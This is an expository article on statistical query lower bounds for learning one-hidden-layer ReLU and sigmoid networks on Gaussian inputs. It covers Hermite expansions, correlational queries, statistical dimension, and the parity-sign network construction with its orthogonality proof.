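# Statistical query lower bounds for learning one-hidden-layer neural networks under Gaussian inputs

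## One-hidden-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and statistical queries

A statistical query lower bound is a theorem about any learner that never inspects individual examples and works only from approximate averages over the data. It sets a minimum on how many averages the learner needs, or on how accurate they must be. Computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation learning takes, has used such bounds since the 1990s. The bounds treated here, which two teams proved in 2020, concern one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with a single layer of hidden units, and one of the simplest kinds of data, inputs from a normal distribution. They drew attention because gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, also relies on averages of this sort.

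### The network and its inputs

A one-hidden-layer network takes a vector x of d real numbers and computes

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + a_2 σ(w_2·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x).

Each of the m terms is a hidden unit. Unit i computes a weighted sum of the inputs, w_i·x, and applies a fixed function σ of one variable, called the activation. The network then adds the results using the output weights a_1, …, a_m, which may be positive or negative. The two most important activations here are the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(t) = max(0, t), and the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which increases smoothly from 0 to 1. Some definitions, including the one in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024), add a constant inside each unit, but the hard networks of 2020 have no such constant. Some papers call a one-hidden-layer network a one-layer or a two-layer network.

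The inputs follow the standard normal distribution on d-dimensional space, so the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the inputs does not change this distribution. If u is a vector of length 1, then u·x is a standard normal variable, and for two such vectors u and v, the correlation between u·x and v·x equals u·v, the cosine of the angle between them. The inputs alone therefore give no information about where the weight vectors point, so the learner has to get it from the labels.

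### What the learner has to achieve

The learner receives information about pairs (x, y), where the label y depends on an unknown network f, and must output a function h, called the hypothesis. The squared error of h is E[(h(x) − f(x))²], where E is the average over fresh Gaussian inputs. Always predicting the mean of f gives an error equal to the variance of f, and any useful learner has to beat that. For weak learning, Li and colleagues require only an improvement of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d.

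*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) allows the hypothesis to be any function with an efficient representation, not just a one-hidden-layer network. It uses "proper" only for learners that output a network of the target's own form. Allowing other hypotheses makes a lower bound stronger, because the bound then also covers learners that train a much larger or deeper network than the target, or that fit a polynomial.

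Nor does the learner have to recover the weights, which may be impossible anyway. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the four-unit network

ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(−x_1) + ReLU(x_2) − ReLU(−x_2)

and the two-unit network

ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(−x_1 − x_2)

both compute x_1 + x_2. No amount of data separates them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that polynomially many examples contain enough information to solve the problem. The open question was whether an efficient algorithm could extract that information. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of the quantities involved, and "superpolynomial" means growing faster than every such power. Quasipolynomial growth, on the order of d^(log d) or d raised to some fixed power of log d, is faster than polynomial but slower than exponential. For d = 1,000, d³ is 10^9, while d^(log₂ d) is about 10^30.

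### Exact, noisy and arbitrary labels

Much in this subject depends on how the labels y relate to the network f. In the realizable, or noise-free, setting, y = f(x) for every example.

With random noise, y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and is independent of x. In a classification version, the labels are +1 or −1, and f(x), which lies between −1 and 1, is the average label at x. The label is therefore +1 with probability (1 + f(x))/2, which is 60% when f(x) = 0.2. Such a target is called a probabilistic concept, and even someone who knows f perfectly will mispredict many labels.

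In agnostic learning, the labels may bear any relation to the inputs, and the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in the class, however badly that function fits. In a milder variant, an adversary shifts each exact label by a small amount. Li and colleagues raise the fair objection that hardness in this variant might come from the adversary and have little to do with the networks. This objection does not apply to hardness results for exact labels.

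### Inner products and Hermite polynomials

The proofs treat functions as if they were vectors. The inner product of f and g under the Gaussian is ⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x)g(x)], and the norm of f is ‖f‖ = √E[f(x)²], so the squared error of a hypothesis h is simply ‖h − f‖². Two functions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. Expanding the square gives

‖f − g‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖g‖² − 2⟨f, g⟩,

and so two orthogonal functions of norm 1 lie at squared distance 2 from each other. The constant 0 lies at squared distance 1 from both. If the target is one of many orthogonal functions, a learner who picks the wrong one does worse than a learner who answers 0 everywhere.

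Hermite polynomials do for the Gaussian what sines and cosines do for periodic functions. In the normalized form that *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) sets out, the first three are

H_0(t) = 1, H_1(t) = t, H_2(t) = (t² − 1)/√2.

The normalized Hermite polynomials H_i(t) each have norm 1 when t is a standard normal variable, and any two are orthogonal. Every function σ of finite norm is a sum of terms c_i H_i(t), where c_i = E[σ(t)H_i(t)] is its Hermite coefficient of degree i. For the ReLU, the coefficients of degree 0, 1 and 2 are 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, 0.5 and about 0.282. Their squares add up to 0.489, and the squared norm of the ReLU is 0.5, so the terms up to degree 2 account for nearly all of it.

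The Hermite coefficients of the ReLU and the sigmoid shrink with degree, but some remain nonzero at arbitrarily high degrees. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, use the fact that the squared ReLU coefficient of degree 2i shrinks only like i^(−2.5), while the odd coefficients from degree 3 on are zero. For the sigmoid, the even coefficients are zero after degree 0, and the nonzero odd ones shrink faster, roughly like e^(−√i) up to constants in the exponent.

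One rule connects these coefficients with the geometry of the weight vectors. If a and b are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, then

E[H_i(a)H_j(b)] = ρ^i when i = j, and 0 otherwise.

Degree 2 is easy to check by hand. For such variables E[a²b²] = 1 + 2ρ², so E[(a² − 1)(b² − 1)]/2 = (1 + 2ρ² − 1)/2 = ρ². Applied to two hidden units with weight vectors u and v of length 1, the rule gives

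⟨σ(u·x), σ(v·x)⟩ = c_0² + c_1²(u·v) + c_2²(u·v)² + …

If u·v = 0.1, the degree-1 parts of the two units contribute to their correlation with a factor of 0.1, the degree-2 parts with 0.01, and the degree-6 parts with one millionth. The hard networks of 2020 are made up only of high-degree parts, so each has almost no correlation with a copy of itself that points in another direction.

### Kearns's query model

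The query model came out of work on noisy data. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the now-standard model of learning, in which an algorithm draws random labelled examples and must produce an accurate hypothesis with high probability and in polynomial time. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird added noise to this model in 1988 by flipping each label, +1 or −1, with some probability η below 1/2. Over the next few years researchers found noise-tolerant algorithms for isolated problems, but no general method.

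Kearns (1993) introduced the statistical query model in *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries*. In this model, the algorithm receives estimates of averages over the data instead of individual examples. Such averages can be recovered from noisy data. When each label flips with probability η, the average of q(x)·y shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η for every function q, so an algorithm that knows η can divide the factor out. In the 1998 journal version, Kearns proved that any class of functions learnable from such estimates is also learnable from noisy examples, at noise rates approaching 1/2, and showed that practically every class then known to be learnable fits the model. The model later proved useful well beyond noise, and *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) lists differential privacy, learning on massively parallel machines and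 a formal theory of evolution among its applications.

In its usual modern form, a statistical query consists of a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ > 0. The learner submits both and receives a number within τ of the true average E[q(x, y)]. The error need not be random. In a lower-bound proof, an imagined adversary chooses each answer within the tolerance to help the learner as little as possible. Goel and colleagues relax the condition on q slightly, requiring only that its norm be at most 1 for each value of the label. Without some such limit, a learner could multiply q by a million and make the tolerance meaningless.

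A learner with real data can answer a query by averaging q over a sample, and a smaller tolerance τ requires a larger sample. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the number of examples per query as on the order of log(M/δ)/τ², for M queries and a total failure probability δ. With the standard constants, one query of tolerance 0.01 takes about 74,000 examples for 95% confidence, and tolerance 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. If τ has to shrink faster than every power of 1/d, the number of examples grows superpolynomially in d.

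### Correlational and general queries

A correlational query has the form q(x)·y. The learner chooses a function q of the input alone and finds out how strongly it correlates with the label. Some papers call these inner-product queries, because the average of q(x)·y is ⟨q, f⟩ when the labels are exact. Reyzin traces the restriction to Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman in 2002, and notes that an equivalent model had appeared in 1995 under the name "learning by distances". A general query may use the label in any way. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the average of y²φ(x) as an example that is not correlational.

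A data set of four examples is enough to show the difference. The target is the network

f(x) = ½ [ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(−x_1 − x_2) − ReLU(x_1 − x_2) − ReLU(−x_1 + x_2)],

and the labels are exact. The last three columns hold the values whose averages the learner wants, where sign(t) is +1 or −1 according to the sign of t.

| x_1 | x_2 | y | sign(x_1)·y | sign(x_1 x_2)·y | y² if \|x_1\| > ½, otherwise 0 |
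|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0** | **0.35** | **0.125** |

The first query is correlational, and its average is zero. Any other correlational query that depends on x_1 alone would also average zero, because the two labels cancel for each value of x_1. The same cancellation occurs under the full Gaussian distribution, since flipping the sign of x_2 flips the sign of f. The second query is also correlational, but it succeeds. Its average is 0.35, so at tolerance 0.05 the learner would receive a number between 0.30 and 0.40. But this query requires testing x_1 and x_2 together. If these were two relevant coordinates among 100, there would be 4,950 pairs to try, and the number of combinations grows quickly when the target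 depends on three, four or ten coordinates.

The third query is general, and it picks up a trace of x_1 without any knowledge of x_2. It returns 0.125 for the examples with large |x_1|, and the matching query for the other two examples returns 0.02. So the size of x_1 affects the size of the label, and the learner can test coordinates one at a time. (On Gaussian data the learner would cap y² at 1, to keep the query within bounds.)

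For labels that are only +1 or −1 the distinction disappears, provided the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. Squaring such a label gives 1 and reveals nothing. More generally, any q(x, y) then equals A(x) + B(x)·y, with

A(x) = (q(x, 1) + q(x, −1))/2 and B(x) = (q(x, 1) − q(x, −1))/2.

The learner can compute the average of A without any data, and the average of B(x)·y is a correlational query. Researchers still routinely use this step. For example, *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (2026) gives a bound for correlational queries on a class of logical formulas, and the same decomposition extends it to all statistical queries. The step fails for the real-valued labels of a neural network, so a bound for correlational queries does not by itself cover general queries.

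Label noise also affects the two kinds of query differently. If y = f(x) + ξ, where ξ is independent of x and has mean zero, the average of q(x)·y is the same as without noise, so a correlational lower bound for exact labels also holds for noisy labels. The noise increases the average of y² by its variance.

### What a bound on queries establishes

Much of the evidence that learning problems are hard assumes that some widely trusted cryptosystem is secure, which nobody has proved, and shows that a fast learner would break it. A statistical query lower bound needs no such assumption. It uses a counting argument. If a large set of candidate targets barely correlate with one another, each approximate answer can rule out only a few of them. The statistical dimension measures how large and how weakly correlated the set is. The bound holds no matter how much computation the learner does between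 queries.

The bound counts queries and their accuracy, so it does not cover algorithms that work on individual examples. The classic case is parity, where the inputs are strings of +1 and −1 and the label is the product of the coordinates in some hidden subset. The 2^d such functions are mutually orthogonal under uniform inputs, and no algorithm can find the right one with a polynomial number of queries of reasonable tolerance. Yet Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds it quickly from individual examples with exact labels. For algorithms that do work through queries, Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that the bound implies a long running time, because very fine tolerance requires a huge sample and each query takes at least one step of computation.

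Hardness results for neural networks existed long before 2020, but most of them used artificial inputs. For example, one can encode the ciphertexts of a public-key cryptosystem as a training set whose labels come from a simple network, and learning that network is then as hard as breaking the cryptosystem. Goel and colleagues observe that such results depend on discrete inputs and produce "relatively unrealistic joint distributions". Gaussian inputs cannot be chosen to encode ciphertexts, so if learning is still hard with them, the difficulty has to come from the network. Theorists have also had the most success with Gaussian inputs. Li and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for a single unit and many algorithms for whole networks whose weights satisfy extra conditions, such as linear independence.

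Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) note in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that hardness under Gaussian inputs is trivial to prove if the network's weights can be arbitrarily large. A steep enough unit is practically a step function, which turns almost every Gaussian coordinate into a bit, so all the earlier hardness constructions for discrete inputs carry over. The networks of Goel and colleagues don't rely on this trick, because their hidden weight vectors have length 1 and their output weights are +1 or −1. The bounds are still worst-case, so they show that some networks in the class are hard to learn, but a typical network may well be easier.

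For correlational queries, Goel and colleagues proved that learning networks of m ReLU or sigmoid units to small squared error takes at least d^(c·log m) queries, for some constant c > 0, unless the tolerance is about d^(−c·log m) or smaller. This bound is quasipolynomial when m is a power of d. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, when m is small relative to d, learning ReLU networks even to a small constant error requires either 2^(d^c) queries or a query with tolerance at most d^(−c·m). Either the number of queries or the inverse tolerance must therefore be superpolynomial in d whenever m grows with d.

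## How many nearly orthogonal targets force many queries

Suppose a learner makes only correlational queries and every answer is 0. If two very different targets are both compatible with these answers, the learner cannot tell them apart, and its hypothesis will be poor for at least one of them. The lower bounds for neural networks use large families of targets in which many targets remain compatible with the answers after any small number of such queries.

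### Parities on bit strings

The argument is easiest to follow with the parities of d coordinates under uniform ±1 inputs. Each parity has norm 1. The product of two parities is another parity, because any shared coordinate contributes x_i² = 1. For example, (x_1 x_2)(x_2 x_3) = x_1 x_3. Every parity of at least one coordinate averages to zero, so the product of any two different parities does too, which makes them orthogonal.

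Now let the learner query the majority vote of x_1, x_2 and x_3. This function equals

g(x) = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − x_1 x_2 x_3)/2.

Its correlation is 1/2 with each of x_1, x_2 and x_3, −1/2 with x_1 x_2 x_3, and 0 with every other parity. At tolerance 0.4, 0 is therefore a valid answer for every parity except these four. When d = 20, that answer rules out only four of the 1,048,576 parities.

The four squared correlations add up to 1, the squared norm of g. Any query's squared correlations with the parities add up to its squared norm, because the parities form an orthonormal basis. A query can therefore correlate strongly with only a few parities, though it can correlate weakly with many.

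In 1994, Blum, Furst and colleagues turned this observation into a general theorem in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*. They defined the statistical query dimension of a class as the largest N for which the class contains N functions with pairwise correlations of at most 1/N³. If N is at least 16 and every query has tolerance N^(−1/3) or larger, the learner needs at least N^(1/3)/2 queries to predict labels of +1 and −1 noticeably better than a coin flip. Because the labels are binary, the theorem also covers general queries, which the adversary answers with the part of the average that is the same for every target, instead of with 0.

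Blum and colleagues also showed that hard targets can be small. They took the parities of log₂ d coordinates out of d. The number of these parities is superpolynomial in d, but each has a truth table of only about d rows, so a decision tree with d leaves can compute it. (The parity-sign networks of 2020 have similar proportions.)

A large statistical query dimension does not rule out algorithms that do not use statistical queries, even on noisy data. There are d^(log log d) parities on the first log d · log log d coordinates, again a superpolynomial number. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* nevertheless gives a polynomial-time algorithm that learns this class from individual examples when random noise flips some of the labels.

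### The count for an orthogonal family

Nothing in the argument depends on bit strings. Let f_1, …, f_N be any functions of norm 1 that are orthogonal under the input distribution, which may be Gaussian, and let g be a query of norm at most 1. Subtracting from g its component along each f_i leaves a function whose squared norm cannot be negative:

0 ≤ ‖g − Σ ⟨g, f_i⟩ f_i‖² = ‖g‖² − Σ ⟨g, f_i⟩².

By Bessel's inequality, the squared correlations therefore sum to at most ‖g‖², which is at most 1. Each target whose correlation with g exceeds τ in absolute value contributes more than τ² to the sum, so there are fewer than 1/τ² such targets.

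The adversary answers every query with 0. Each answer excludes fewer than 1/τ² targets, so q queries exclude fewer than q/τ². If q is at most (N − 1)τ², at least two targets remain, and either is consistent with every answer. The squared distance between them is 2, so any hypothesis has squared error at least 1/2 on one of them. To guarantee a smaller error, the learner must make more than (N − 1)τ² queries.

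Choosing later queries based on earlier answers doesn't help. All the answers are 0, so a deterministic learner could write down its whole list of queries in advance.

Suppose there is one target for every choice of 10 coordinates out of 1,000. Then

N = 1,000!/(10! · 990!) ≈ 2.6 × 10^23.

At τ = 0.001, one query excludes fewer than a million targets, so the learner needs at least about 2.6 × 10^17 queries, which would take more than eight years at a billion queries per second.

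Learning remains almost as hard when a weak hypothesis is enough. The constant 0 has squared error 1 on every target. If a hypothesis h improves on this by more than δ for some target f, then expanding ‖h − f‖² shows that h, rescaled to norm 1, has a correlation above √δ with f. By Bessel's inequality, this can hold for fewer than 1/δ targets. A single hypothesis therefore beats 0 by more than 0.01 on fewer than 100 of the 2.6 × 10^23 targets.

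Making random choices does not help the learner much either. Suppose someone draws the target at random from the family. Any trillion queries at τ = 0.001 exclude at most four targets in a million, so the learner almost certainly receives zero as the answer to every query.

### Families that are only nearly orthogonal

Bessel's inequality requires orthogonal targets, and exact orthogonality is hard to arrange. Szörényi's *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009) gives a short argument that needs only small correlations. Suppose the targets have norm 1 and any two of them have correlation at most κ in absolute value. Let A be the set of targets whose correlation with the query g is at least τ, let |A| be its size, and let F be the sum of the targets in A. The proof compares two estimates of ⟨g, F⟩.

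By the choice of A, this inner product is at least |A|τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ‖g‖·‖F‖, and so at most ‖F‖. Expanding the square gives ‖F‖² ≤ |A| + |A|²κ, where the first term comes from each target paired with itself and the second from all other pairs. Together,

|A|²τ² ≤ |A| + |A|²κ, and hence |A| ≤ 1/(τ² − κ) when τ² > κ.

The same bound holds for targets whose correlation with g is −τ or lower. So an answer of 0 excludes at most 2/(τ² − κ) targets, and excluding nearly all N targets takes about N(τ² − κ)/2 queries. With κ = 1/N, this is (Nτ² − 1)/2, which is how Szörényi states the theorem.

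The proof needs τ² > κ because the targets may share a component. Suppose each target contains the same function u of norm 1, multiplied by 0.01, and the targets are otherwise orthogonal. Their pairwise correlations are then 0.0001. The query u has correlation 0.01 with every target, so if τ < 0.01, the answer 0 would rule out every target. The proof, which answers every query with 0, then fails, even though the query would not help the learner tell the targets apart.

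Sometimes a few pairs of targets correlate strongly while most hardly correlate at all, and then the largest correlation gives too pessimistic a picture. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, therefore worked with averages. Their main problem concerned dense groups hidden in random graphs, where two candidate groups correlate strongly only if they share many members, and few pairs do. For a finite set C of functions, the average correlation is

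ρ(C) = (1/|C|²) Σ |⟨f, g⟩|,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs f, g in C, including each function with itself. The statistical dimension of C at threshold γ is the largest number s such that every subset with at least |C|/s members has average correlation at most γ. A large s means that even small subsets look uncorrelated on average.

For example, in a family of a million orthogonal functions of norm 1, a subset of n functions has average correlation n/n² = 1/n, because only the n pairs of a function with itself contribute. Every subset of 100 or more functions therefore has average correlation at most 0.01, so the statistical dimension at threshold 0.01 is 1,000,000/100 = 10,000.

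For N functions with squared norms at most β and pairwise correlations at most κ, the average over a subset of size n is at most κ + (β − κ)/n. Goel and colleagues adapt the resulting bound from Feldman and colleagues:

s ≥ N(γ − κ)/(β − κ) for every γ > κ.

When κ = 0 and β = 1, this is Nγ, and the choice γ = τ² recovers Nτ².

Goel and colleagues apply the following theorem to neural networks. Suppose every function in C has norm greater than ε, and let s be the statistical dimension of C at threshold γ. Then any learner that makes only correlational queries of norm at most 1 and tolerance √γ needs on the order of s queries to reach squared error ε². Their proof gives a lower bound of s/2 queries.

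The proof again uses the sum F of all functions in a set A. Here, A contains the functions whose correlation with a given query exceeds τ = √γ. If A held more than |C|/s functions, its average correlation would be at most γ, so ‖F‖ would be at most |A|√γ. But the inner product of the query with F exceeds |A|τ = |A|√γ, a contradiction. If we include negative correlations, each answer of 0 excludes at most a fraction 2/s of the class.

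The move from parities to real-valued functions required no new idea. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), Vitaly Feldman pointed out that the only property of Boolean functions that earlier proofs used is that their norm is 1. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) extends the argument to targets with any finite number of output values by measuring how often two functions agree.

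### Conditions on targets, queries and answers

The targets must not be close to zero. If the members of an orthogonal family have norm 10^(−6) and the learner's tolerance is 0.001, then 0 is a valid answer to every query for every target, so no number of queries would identify the target. But the learner does not need to identify it, because the constant function 0 already has squared error 10^(−12). Goel and colleagues therefore have to prove separately that the norms of their networks are not too small.

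The required norm depends on what the learner may output, but only by a constant factor. The proof adds the zero function to the class and shows that the learner cannot distinguish it from some other target c. If the learner must output a member of the class, a norm above ε is enough. A learner free to output anything could choose c/2, which is equally far from 0 and c, so the norm of c must exceed 2ε.

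Authors also differ on whether to normalize the functions. Vempala and Wilmes (2018), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, subtract each function's mean and divide by its standard deviation before measuring correlation, so a constant shared by all the targets doesn't affect the correlations. Goel and colleagues do not normalize, so the size of the functions enters the bound directly.

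Queries need a limit on their size as well. Szörényi notes that unbounded queries make learning trivial, and strings of three bits are enough to see why. Number the eight inputs from 0 to 7 and let the query have the value 8·2^j on input j. Under uniform inputs, the average of the query times the label is

y_0 + 2y_1 + 4y_2 + … + 128y_7,

where y_j is the label of input j, either +1 or −1. Every possible labelling gives a different odd number between −255 and 255. A single answer with tolerance 1/2 therefore reveals the entire target. Limiting the norm to 1 prevents this.

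The assumption about answers is more open to objection. When a learner averages over real data, the errors are random and don't come from deliberately rounding small correlations to 0. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that all known lower bounds for statistical queries rely crucially on coordinated errors, so they also studied a learner that picks a yes-or-no question about an example and receives the true answer for one fresh random example.

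They showed that statistical queries can simulate such a learner. For each question, the simulation queries the approximate probability of "yes" and then flips a coin with that bias. If the tolerance is fine enough, the coin flips are almost indistinguishable from real answers. The learner therefore needs on the order of √N fresh examples to learn a class of N ±1-valued functions with pairwise correlations of at most 1/N, even when no adversary chooses the answers. Yang had proved a bound of about N/log N in 2005, under a stricter condition on the correlations. Neither result covers a learner that stores its examples and examines each one in full.

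A lower bound for one hard subfamily of one-hidden-layer networks also applies to the whole class, because a learner for the whole class must succeed on every subfamily. There is therefore no need to compute the statistical dimension of the whole class, which is infinite and has many highly correlated members. The bound holds even if the learner knows all N candidates and the exact input distribution, but not which candidate produced the labels.

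### Many queries or accurate queries

The bound is equivalent to q · (1/τ²) > N − 1. Since 1/τ² is roughly the number of examples needed to answer one query, the number of queries times the number of examples per query must be at least about N. For the family with 10 relevant coordinates out of 1,000, this gives the following figures.

| Tolerance τ | Examples per query, about 1/τ² | Minimum number of queries, about Nτ² |
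|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.6 × 10^21 |
| 0.001 | 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| 10^(−6) | 10^12 | 2.6 × 10^11 |
| 10^(−9) | 10^18 | 260,000 |
| 2 × 10^(−12) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1 |

A learner can use fewer queries if the answers are more accurate. Szörényi shows this by testing many targets at once. The sum of B orthogonal targets, divided by √B, has norm 1 and correlation 1/√B with each of them. At τ = 0.001, a learner can bundle 200,000 targets into one query. If the true target is in the bundle, the correlation is about 0.0022, which the learner can distinguish from 0. Testing every bundle takes about 1.3 × 10^18 queries, and repeatedly halving the right bundle to find the target takes about 18 more. The total is only about five times the lower bound.

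A learner can identify the target with 78 queries if the tolerance is fine enough. It numbers the N targets in binary, adds up those whose first digit is 1, and subtracts those whose first digit is 0. This sum, divided by √N, has correlation +1/√N or −1/√N with the true target, so the sign of the answer gives the target's first digit. The learner needs one such query for each of the 78 digits. But the tolerance must be below 1/√N, about 2 × 10^(−12), and estimating a single answer that precisely from data would take on the order of 10^23 examples.

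No bound of this kind can hold at zero tolerance. Blum and colleagues point out that a learner with exact answers can ask whether a particular labelled example has nonzero probability, and so can find the target's value at any input.

A superpolynomial lower bound requires N to grow faster than every power of d. The number of queries and 1/τ² then cannot both be polynomial in d. The 1994 theorem uses a single number for both, setting τ = N^(−1/3) and obtaining a lower bound of about N^(1/3) queries. Feldman and colleagues stress the advantage of treating the number of queries and the tolerance separately, especially when the target depends on only a few of many coordinates. In the example above, with a tolerance of 0.001, the separate form gives a lower bound of 2.6 × 10^17 queries, while the 1994 form gives only about 3.2 × 10^7. The 1994 bound, however, holds even for a tolerance as fine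 as 1.6 × 10^(−8).

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) find the same trade-off for network width in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. They consider learners whose first layer stays fixed as long as all the feedback is zero. They measure how many genuinely different functions the hidden units compute at the start, because each one gives the learner another chance of a nonzero answer. For parities of k out of d coordinates, with k fixed, a version of this measure that ignores the signs of the weights must be about d^(k−1)·τ², up to logarithmic factors. So a network with more varied hidden units can learn from less accurate feedback.

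When the targets are only nearly orthogonal, their correlations limit the tolerance the bound can cover, however large the family is. Diakonikolas and colleagues use exponentially many targets with small pairwise correlations κ. At a tolerance slightly above √κ, the number of queries is still exponential, but below √κ the argument gives no bound. They therefore prove that a learner needs either exponentially many queries or at least one very accurate query.

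## An exactly orthogonal family built from parity signs

The counting argument needs a large family of orthogonal targets, and parities on bit strings form one. Their closest counterpart on Gaussian inputs is the product of the signs of a set of coordinates. These products are also orthogonal, because the signs of independent Gaussian coordinates are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. But each product jumps between +1 and −1 wherever one of its coordinates passes through 0. A network of ReLU or sigmoid units is continuous, so it can approximate these jumps only with very steep units, which require very large weights. Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, considered approximating parities this way but decided against it, because the continuous approximation would give a much weaker bound on the tolerance.

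### Lower bounds before 2020

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) proves one hardness result for natural targets and another for natural inputs. In the first, the target is almost any network that sums a slowly growing number of ReLU units and clips the total to [0, 1]. Every polynomial-time learner that is unaffected by linear changes of coordinates, such as gradient descent on data rescaled to have uncorrelated inputs, fails on this target for some input distribution, which may be highly artificial. The proof assumes that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard.

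In Shamir's second result, the inputs may be Gaussian and the target is a wave such as cos(2π w·x), where w has length 2r and an unknown direction. At any point during training, the gradient of the squared error hardly depends on that direction. The gradient's variance over random directions is at most of order e^(−c·min(d, r²)), for some constant c > 0. The error surface is therefore almost flat except near the solution. But the result applies only to gradients, and Song and colleagues point out that small networks of the usual units cannot compute these smooth waves.

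Song and colleagues built nearly periodic waves out of sigmoid units. Each target applies such a wave to the sum of the coordinates in a subset S of the d inputs. Two typical subsets S and T differ in many coordinates. If we fix the sum over the coordinates they share, the sum over the others still spreads across many periods, so the wave's average hardly depends on the fixed value. The two targets are therefore almost uncorrelated. A learner needs at least 2^(c·d)/(λs²) queries, where s is the steepness of the units and λ limits how fast a query may change with the label.

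This bound is exponential and covers queries that use the label in any way, as long as they stay within the limit λ. Its weakness is that its tolerance only allows answers as accurate as averages over roughly s²d examples, so covering more accurate answers requires steeper units. For example, covering a learner that averages d^5 examples per query requires s to be about d². Steeper units also require a larger network, with about s√d units up to a logarithmic factor. Goel and colleagues conclude that the result cannot rule out gradient descent with large batches of examples at each step.

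Vempala and Wilmes, in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reached much finer tolerances with polynomials. Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and their targets have the form P(u·x), where P is a fixed polynomial of degree k and u is one of N random directions. Two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of at most about √(log N/d), and the correlation between their targets is roughly the k-th power of that inner product. A learner limited to correlational queries needs on the order of N of them, even if each answer is as accurate as an average over d^(c·k) examples.

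The difficulty lies in the targets. A superpolynomial bound requires k to grow with d, and a polynomial of degree k in d variables, written out in full, then has superpolynomially many coefficients. Goel and colleagues object to this description length and note that the polynomials take very small values at most inputs. The literature still lacked a family of small networks with ordinary units that stays hard on Gaussian inputs at every polynomial tolerance.

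### The construction

Goel and colleagues kept the parity but moved it from the inputs to the output weights. Choose a set S of k coordinates out of d, and let x_S be the vector of these k entries of x. The network has one hidden unit for every vector w of k signs, and the output weight of that unit is χ(w), the product of the signs in w:

g_S(x) = Σ χ(w) σ(w·x_S/√k), summed over all w in {−1, +1}^k.

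For k = 3 and S = {1, 2, 3}, the vector w = (+1, −1, +1) has χ(w) = −1 and contributes −σ((x_1 − x_2 + x_3)/√3). The network has m = 2^k hidden units. Dividing by √k gives every hidden weight vector length 1, and half of the output weights are +1 and half −1. There is one network for each choice of S, so the family has

N = d!/(k!(d − k)!)

members, and k coordinate numbers are enough to describe any of them.

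Goel and colleagues also allow the network to apply an increasing odd function ψ, such as tanh, to the sum. The output f_S(x) = ψ(g_S(x)) can then be kept between −1 and 1, as their theorem for binary labels requires. If ψ(t) = t, this is an ordinary one-hidden-layer network.

### Why the networks are orthogonal

Let z be a vector of d signs, and let x∘z be the input x with the sign of x_i flipped wherever z_i = −1. Let z_S be the part of z that belongs to S, and let χ_S(z) be the product of its entries. The proof rests on the identity

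g_S(x∘z) = χ_S(z) g_S(x).

To see why it holds, note that flipping signs in the input has the same effect as flipping them in the weights: w·(x∘z)_S = (w∘z_S)·x_S. On the flipped input, unit w therefore outputs exactly what unit v = w∘z_S outputs on the original input. The flip only shuffles the outputs of the hidden units. Since χ(w) = χ_S(z)χ(v), the sum becomes

g_S(x∘z) = Σ χ(w) σ((w∘z_S)·x_S/√k) = χ_S(z) Σ χ(v) σ(v·x_S/√k) = χ_S(z) g_S(x).

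An odd function ψ carries a change of sign through to the output, so f_S satisfies the same identity.

Now take two different sets S and T of size k. Some coordinate i belongs to S but not to T. Flipping the sign of x_i alone changes the sign of g_S and leaves g_T unchanged, so it changes the sign of the product g_S·g_T. If the flip does not alter the distribution of the inputs, the average of the product must equal its own negative, and is therefore zero. (Goel and colleagues average over all 2^d sign patterns at once and use the orthogonality of parities, which comes to the same thing.)

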